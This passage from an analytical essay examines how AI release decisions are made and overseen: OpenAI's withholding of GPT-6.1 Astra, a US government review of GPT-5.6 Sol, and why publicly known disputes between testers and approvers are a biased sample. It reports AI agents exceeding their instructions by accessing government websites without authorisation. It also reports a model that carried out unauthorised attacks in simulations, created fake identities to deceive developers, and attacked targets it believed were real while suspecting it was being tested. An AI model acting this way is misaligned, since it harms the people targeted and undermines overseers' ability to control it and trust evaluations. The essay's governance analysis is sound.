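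Outsiders know much less about who made the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide after hearing from its Safety Advisory Group. But the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision only to OpenAI and doesn't mention the advisory group, the board, or anyone at the company who wanted to go ahead with the release. The researchers may have won an argument with managers, or everyone may have agreed as soon as they saw the results.

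The refusal had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be cautious. According to Beaumont, it had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Its president was due at the White House the next day to discuss AI safety with other company leaders. The decision therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with the same test results without that pressure.

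The delay to OpenAI's flagship line was also fairly short. Jackson reports that the company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next Astra model, came out on 17 November, about seven weeks after the refusal. A company can accept a delay of that length more easily than an indefinite one. On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

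Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the press accounts give no pass mark or test scores. She compared it with its predecessor, which isn't very reassuring. On the day of the refusal, the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The examples Jackson quotes include creating fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it said were real.

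Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it, because it had a financial stake and a rival might show less restraint. Jackson wants a regulatory framework that lets governments assess each model and decide whether it is safe enough. Whether this would improve decisions depends on what the government's reviewers know, and the US government's involvement that summer gives little indication of that.

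### The government's review of GPT-5.6 Sol

Axios reported on 25 June 2026 that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to restrict the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials would approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. Altman told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that this was "not our preferred long term model".

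No law gave officials the right to veto the launch. But 13 days earlier, Anthropic had cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a directive from the Commerce Department, so OpenAI had good reason to cooperate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, officials seem to have gained real authority over the launch without formal authority, because they could harm the company in other ways rather than because they were better informed. Axios' source gave a friendlier explanation, that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

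The public had neither the criteria nor the evidence behind the government's decision that OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release. *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarises a TechCrunch article of the same title, published on 9 July. It describes the article as being about the lack of transparency in how the government evaluates and approves advanced models. CSET analyst Mina Narayanan contributed to the article.

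Officials may not have had clear criteria. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay written while the limits were in force, argues that the administration didn't know which safety standards would satisfy it. The essay predicts that officials would therefore refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. That prediction seems too pessimistic, since TechCrunch reported on an approval two weeks after the restrictions became public. But without a published standard, a quick approval is as hard to assess as a refusal. Officials may have run thorough tests of their own, or they may have read OpenAI's results and accepted its assurances.

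It is therefore impossible to tell whether this review provided any new information for the decision. Altman's memo shows that OpenAI disliked the procedure, but not whether the company's testers and the government's reviewers disagreed about the danger.

The administration also reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release, again on a voluntary basis. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "productive process". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was interviewing him at an event, and Lutnick's department had issued the directive against Anthropic's models, so criticising the review there would have been awkward. OpenAI released the model after the review, and it later attacked targets in the British simulations. The American reviewers may have missed this behaviour, seen it and thought it acceptable, or looked only at whether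 criminals could misuse the model.

### Why the known cases are a poor sample

| Decision | Did the approver get the warning? | What seems to have gone wrong | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features and the India test, 2022 | Only after a director asked or an employee spoke up | Knowledge didn't reach the board | Toner and Hagey, with Altman disputing Toner's account |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Probably, as a vague impression | Measured approval outweighed testers' judgement | OpenAI |
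| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports and Altman's memo |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Nothing obvious, since the launch stopped | OpenAI, through the press |

None of these cases clearly involves an approver who understood a specific, serious warning and released the model anyway. The GPT-4o update comes closest, but its testers hadn't identified the fault. This doesn't show that such decisions are rare, because outsiders learn about a disagreement only when something makes it public. Millions of people could notice a sycophantic chatbot within days, but if a company overruled a warning about a 1% chance of catastrophe, 99 times out of 100 no catastrophe would follow and outsiders would have no reason to ask questions.

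Refusals to release a model can be just as hard to see. GPT-6.1 Astra already had a name and a planned launch date when OpenAI stopped it, and a newspaper found out. A company that abandons a model earlier, or trains it for another month because a tester is worried, has no reason to say so.

Even a small difference in publicity can badly distort how often a company appears to overrule its testers. Suppose testers object to 20 of a company's 100 releases, and the company heeds 15 objections and overrules five. If one of the heeded objections and two of the overruled ones become public, outsiders will think the company overrules its testers two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is a quarter. The distortion could also run the other way, since companies have more reason to publicise their restraint than their mistakes. None of these figures would measure how often testers and approvers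 agreed because both had missed the same danger.

All four cases come from OpenAI, which is also weak evidence that it handles disagreements worse than its rivals. Its disagreements may be more likely to become public because it has a very large number of users, attracts a lot of press attention and published a candid account of one of its failures. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over a warning threshold became public because METR could publish its view, whereas a company's own testers usually can't.

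Companies could make the sample less biased without revealing anything about their models. Each year, they could publish how many releases at least one tester objected to in writing, and how many of those they stopped, changed or released as planned. Managers might then discourage written objections to keep the numbers low. To guard against this, an embedded evaluator could compare the written objections with what testers say in private.
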